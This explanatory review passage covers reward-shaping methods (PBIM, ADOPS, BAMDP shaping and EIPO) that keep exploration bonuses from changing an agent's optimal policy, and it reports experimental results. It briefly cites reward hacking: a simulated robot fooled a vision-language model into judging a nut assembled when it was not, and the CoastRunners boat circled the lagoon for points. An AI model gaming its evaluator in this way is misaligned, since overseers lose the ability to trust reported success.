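Distance depends only on where the agent is, so it can serve as an ordinary potential. Novelty cannot, because RND's bonus for a room depends on everything the agent has seen since training began. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method for such bonuses called PBIM, short for potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent collects its bonus as usual until the last step of the game, then pays all of it back. If F_n is the bonus at step *n* and the game lasts N steps, the last step costs

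Σ F_n / γ^(N−1−n), for n from 0 to N−2

The later penalty that cancels a bonus is divided by a power of γ, because discounting would otherwise make it count for less than the bonus did. With γ = 0.9, an agent that visits B once and then leaves gains 0.3 on its first step and loses 0.3 / 0.81 = 0.37 on its third.

At any point in the game, PBIM will cancel the bonuses still to come by subtracting them later. It will also subtract the bonuses from earlier steps, but the agent can no longer change that amount, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Forbes and colleagues use this to prove that PBIM leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any task that ends, provided that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. RND meets this condition, but empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's future actions can have a large effect, does not.

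A bonus that is always deducted in full at the end of the game can help only because the agent is slow to learn about the deduction. The deduction comes long after the actions that caused it, so for a while the agent seeks the bonus as if it would keep it. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay, but a large deduction at the end of every game may teach the agent that the places it reaches late are bad, and in a hard exploration task the goal is often one of those places. They therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from the bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

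The main test was DoorKey, a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited the same square in the current game, with or without the key. The table gives the number of training steps each agent needed and, in brackets, the average length of its games afterwards.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
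|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.95 million (35.9) | did not learn | did not learn |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.88 million (60.5) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| PBIM | 2.29 million (37.1) | did not learn | did not learn |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.67 million (51.8) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

With the two larger bonuses, the agent using normalised PBIM learned faster and found shorter routes than the agent using the ordinary bonus. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary agent learned faster, possibly because the PBIM agent learned to ignore its bonus before it had solved the task. The researchers appear to have trained each agent once per setting, so chance could explain some of these differences. Plain PBIM, which has the same guarantee as normalised PBIM, failed in two of the three settings.

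In a second test, a Q-learner had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. It never reached the goal with RND's bonus, but with normalised PBIM it did as well as with no bonus. On a much longer cliff, where a bonus might have been useful, normalised PBIM raised the average return, but no agent learned a reliable route.

### Correcting only the bonuses that do harm

The amount PBIM deducts at the end of a game becomes very large in long games. If the agent in the first example goes back and forth for 100 steps, it collects 0.3 on every second step and loses about 53,500 at the end. Games of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the deduction for a bonus from the first step is more than 10¹⁹ times the bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM on this game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. The agent almost immediately settled on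 standing still and never scored a point.

They also tried two other ways to remove a bonus's lasting effect. Generalized reward matching, an extension of PBIM, subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. Even with the best delay, a single step, agents scored significantly lower than agents with plain RND. PIES steadily reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, but their scores dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

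PBIM and reward matching make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does, which is safe but also removes harmless bonuses. For instance, a bonus equal to the score only doubles every reward, so it cannot change which policy is best. The penalty on a fatal move is also harmless, yet PBIM would add it back at the end of the game.

The 2025 method, ADOPS, interferes only when a bonus would reverse a choice. The agent keeps separate estimates of future score and future bonus. Let V_E and V_I be those estimates for the current state, Q_E the expected score after the chosen action, F the bonus for that action, and s′ the next state. ADOPS calculates

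Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

which is the change in the bonus that would make the action exactly as good, in total, as the agent's usual play. If the action is worse than usual for the score and Ω is negative, ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than the size of Ω. If the action is at least as good as usual for the score and Ω is positive, it raises the bonus by Ω. Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone.

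In the first example, suppose the agent currently leaves at once and its estimates are correct. A trip to B has an expected score of 0.81, compared with 1 for leaving, and the agent expects no other bonus. Then Ω = 1 − 0.81 − 0.3 = −0.11, so ADOPS cuts the bonus from 0.3 to just under 0.19, which makes the trip worth slightly less than leaving. ADOPS would have left a bonus of 0.1 unchanged.

Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies, even in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on future actions. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. The first assumption is hard to meet in a game that needs a bonus. If B led to a treasure the agent had never found, the agent's estimates would be the same as in the example, and ADOPS would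 cut the bonus by the same amount. Because the estimates are worst early in training, the researchers also tested ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers ran RND, PIES and each version of ADOPS 20 times, and each version of reward matching 10 times. Every version of ADOPS ended with a higher average score than RND alone and clearly outperformed PIES and reward matching. ADOPES's lead over RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence because ADOPES was one of three versions and the test covered a single game. A version that started with half the usual bonus learned fastest, so RND's standard weight was probably too high for this setup.

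### Bonuses for what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object for another reason to taking back the bonus at the end of each game. Information that an agent gathers in one game is still useful in the next, so the agent should keep a bonus that represents information when the game ends.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) treats learning itself as a decision problem. The state includes the agent's physical surroundings and everything it has observed so far, and a learning algorithm is a policy for this larger problem. The best algorithm earns the highest expected return over the agent's whole life, averaged over the worlds it might be in.

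It distinguishes two kinds of value that a bonus can stand for. The *value of opportunity* is what a physical state is worth to an agent that has learned nothing yet, for example because the state is close to a known goal. The *value of information* is the additional return the agent can earn from that state because of what it has learned. An agent that searches part of a maze and finds nothing gains value of information because it has less left to search, but it gains none from watching a noisy television, no matter how surprising the pictures are.

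Lidayan and colleagues then let the potential φ depend on the whole history *h*, so that the bonus is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

The paper proves that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that any other form would change it in some world. The proof again relies on the bonuses cancelling out, this time over the agent's whole life.

The researchers tested the theorem by training a neural network to play a slot-machine game with two levers and ten pulls. One lever paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network had to find out which was which. Early in training it switched levers too often. To encourage it to stay with a lever that had paid, the researchers used a potential equal to the number of times it had pulled the first lever that paid. The network then learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they gave it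 the same number directly as a bonus, it stayed with the first lever that paid even when that was the bad one.

This theorem concerns the choice of a learning algorithm, whereas most game-playing agents use a fixed algorithm to learn a policy. For these agents, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy with the bonus eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy without it. This is because the potential eventually has almost no room left to rise, and from then on no policy can gain much from it.

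The number of different levers an agent has tried can serve as a potential for reward shaping. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, shaping with this potential led a DQN agent to try more levers without distracting it from the rewarding one later. A bonus for varied behaviour kept the agent switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones.

In the example with the side room, the potential could rise from 0 to 1/3 when the agent first enters B and stay at 1/3 afterwards. The first visit would earn the usual 0.3, and later visits would earn no bonus. But every later step, wherever the agent goes, would subtract 1/3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.033 from the reward, which gives the agent a small reason to end the game early. The proof therefore assumes games of equal length. For games that can end early, Lidayan and colleagues apply all the remaining penalties at the last step.

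Their largest test used Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed for the other. Each step costs 1 point until the car reaches the flag. The researchers ran each of three bonuses ten times:

- A reward for being far from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the flag, because reaching it ends the game and the bonus with it.
- The same distance as an ordinary potential did no harm but did not help either, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back.
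- A potential based on the greatest distance so far in training does not fall when the car rolls back. With this bonus, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than with no bonus.

The second and third bonuses both preserve the best policy, at least in the long run, but only the third made that policy easier to find.

### Adjusting the bonus by the score it costs

The oldest of the four methods changes only the bonus's weight. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues point out that no single weight suits all games, or even all stages of one game. Their algorithm, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), lets the agent pursue score and bonus together as long as it scores as high as the best policy for the score alone.

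Nobody knows that best score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it for comparison. The main policy learns from the reward

(1 + α) × score + bonus

and α changes according to how the two policies compare. If the main policy earns less score than the other one, α rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If it earns more, the bonus is evidently helping and α falls. In the first example, a main policy that goes back and forth scores nothing while the score-only policy scores 1, so α rises. Once it passes about 0.58, leaving at once is worth more than looping.

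EIPO compares the main policy with the best policy found so far, not with the best possible score, so it has no guarantee like those of the other three methods. If the main policy did match the best possible score, the bonus could only choose between equally good policies. EIPO also uses games played by one policy to estimate the returns of the other, which works only while the two behave similarly. The lack of a guarantee may be an advantage in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, because as long as the score-only policy earns nothing, the main policy can easily match it while the bonus drives exploration.

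Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND's bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game. They measured how likely one method is to beat another across the games.

| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---:|
| RND with a fixed weight, against the score alone | 0.49 |
| EIPO, against the score alone | 0.65 |
| EIPO, against a bonus that fades on a schedule | 0.59 |

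With a fixed weight, the bonus was as likely to hurt as to help, as Taiga and colleagues also found. With EIPO, the bonus helped more often than not, and the 95% confidence interval for the probability of beating the score-only agent was 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO still failed to beat that agent about a third of the time, and these probabilities do not measure how large the gains were.

In the games where RND already helped, EIPO kept the benefit but did not clearly add to it. EIPO averaged 436 and RND 385, measured relative to the score-only agent, but both confidence intervals run from about 100 or less to more than 750. Tuning RND's weight separately for a few games did not bring it level with EIPO. The fading schedule may have done worse than EIPO because in some games, such as Carnival, EIPO increased the bonus's relative weight late in training. With a different novelty bonus, EIPO's gains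 were less consistent.

### Safe bonuses and limited learners

A guarantee about optimal policies doesn't ensure that an agent will find one. Besides the faulty bonus, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two correct potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. The agents could see only a small area around them. In the lava grid, the shortest-path potential raised the average success rate over training from 56% to 84% with the wider of two fields of view, and from 44% to 79% with the narrower. The straight-line potential, which often rewards moving toward the lava, made no clear difference.

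Both potentials also made agents die more often early in training. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of games with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without a bonus. The potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of a game, where they had to be zero. Halfway to the goal, an agent therefore gained 0.5 by stepping into the lava but only about 0.12 by taking the best step forward. The discounted bonuses add up to the same amount over the whole game either way, but an inexperienced agent encounters the large reward first.

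In an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, all ten agents with the narrower view learned without a bonus. With the shortest-path potential, three of ten got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected the small bonus that a negative potential gives for standing still. They shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

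An implementation error can also break the cancellation. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of a stored bonus's two terms when the potential changes. Suppose the potential of B rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the program updates the reward for entering B but not the penalty for leaving it. Entering now adds 0.45 and leaving still subtracts 0.3 after discounting, so each trip gives a net gain of 0.15.

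Designers are also using potential-based bonuses with less reliable sources of advice. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model trained on images and text supplies the potential, and its mistakes do not change the optimal policies as long as the potential is zero when the game ends. This could have helped with the simulated robot that learned to fool a vision-language model into judging a nut assembled when it was not, if the robot had also received a reward based on the simulator's own check. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can still slow learning by any amount. Many designers also use bonuses that lack the guarantee of unchanged optimal policies. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), two current novelty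 bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may change the best policy.

For some limited agents, a bonus has to change the best policy to be of any use. The foraging bird that could not see its worm needed a reward for moving on that lasted its whole life. Lidayan and colleagues do give a limit on the damage when an agent plans only *k* steps ahead. A bonus with a potential of at most φ_max and rewards of at most R_max can leave such an agent short of the best return by no more than

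2γ^k (φ_max + R_max · γ/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a potential up to 10, the highest possible return is 100. The limit is about 80 for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead and below 0.01 for one that looks 1,000 steps ahead. About 7 of the 80 comes from the bonus, and the rest comes from looking only 100 steps ahead. The guarantee is therefore strongest for agents that look far ahead, which are also the least likely to need a bonus.

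### When the designer wants the goal to change

All four methods keep the score as the goal, even when the score is wrong. In CoastRunners, for example, circling in the lagoon is the best policy for the score, and it would remain the best policy with any bonus converted by PBIM.

These methods would also undo a designer's attempt to correct the score with a penalty. Suppose the designer deducts points for each lap of the lagoon. PBIM would return the deducted points at the end of the race. ADOPS, given accurate estimates, would raise the bonus until the penalty no longer discouraged circling, because circling earns the best score. EIPO would increase the weight on the score until the boat circled again. *IncentRL* (2026), which adds a penalty for outcomes the designer does not want, deliberately allows the penalty to change the best policy. The paper argues that whether this is a fault depends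 on whether the designer means the preference as guidance or as a further requirement of the task. A designer who means it as a requirement should put it in the objective reward, where PBIM, ADOPS and EIPO would protect it too.
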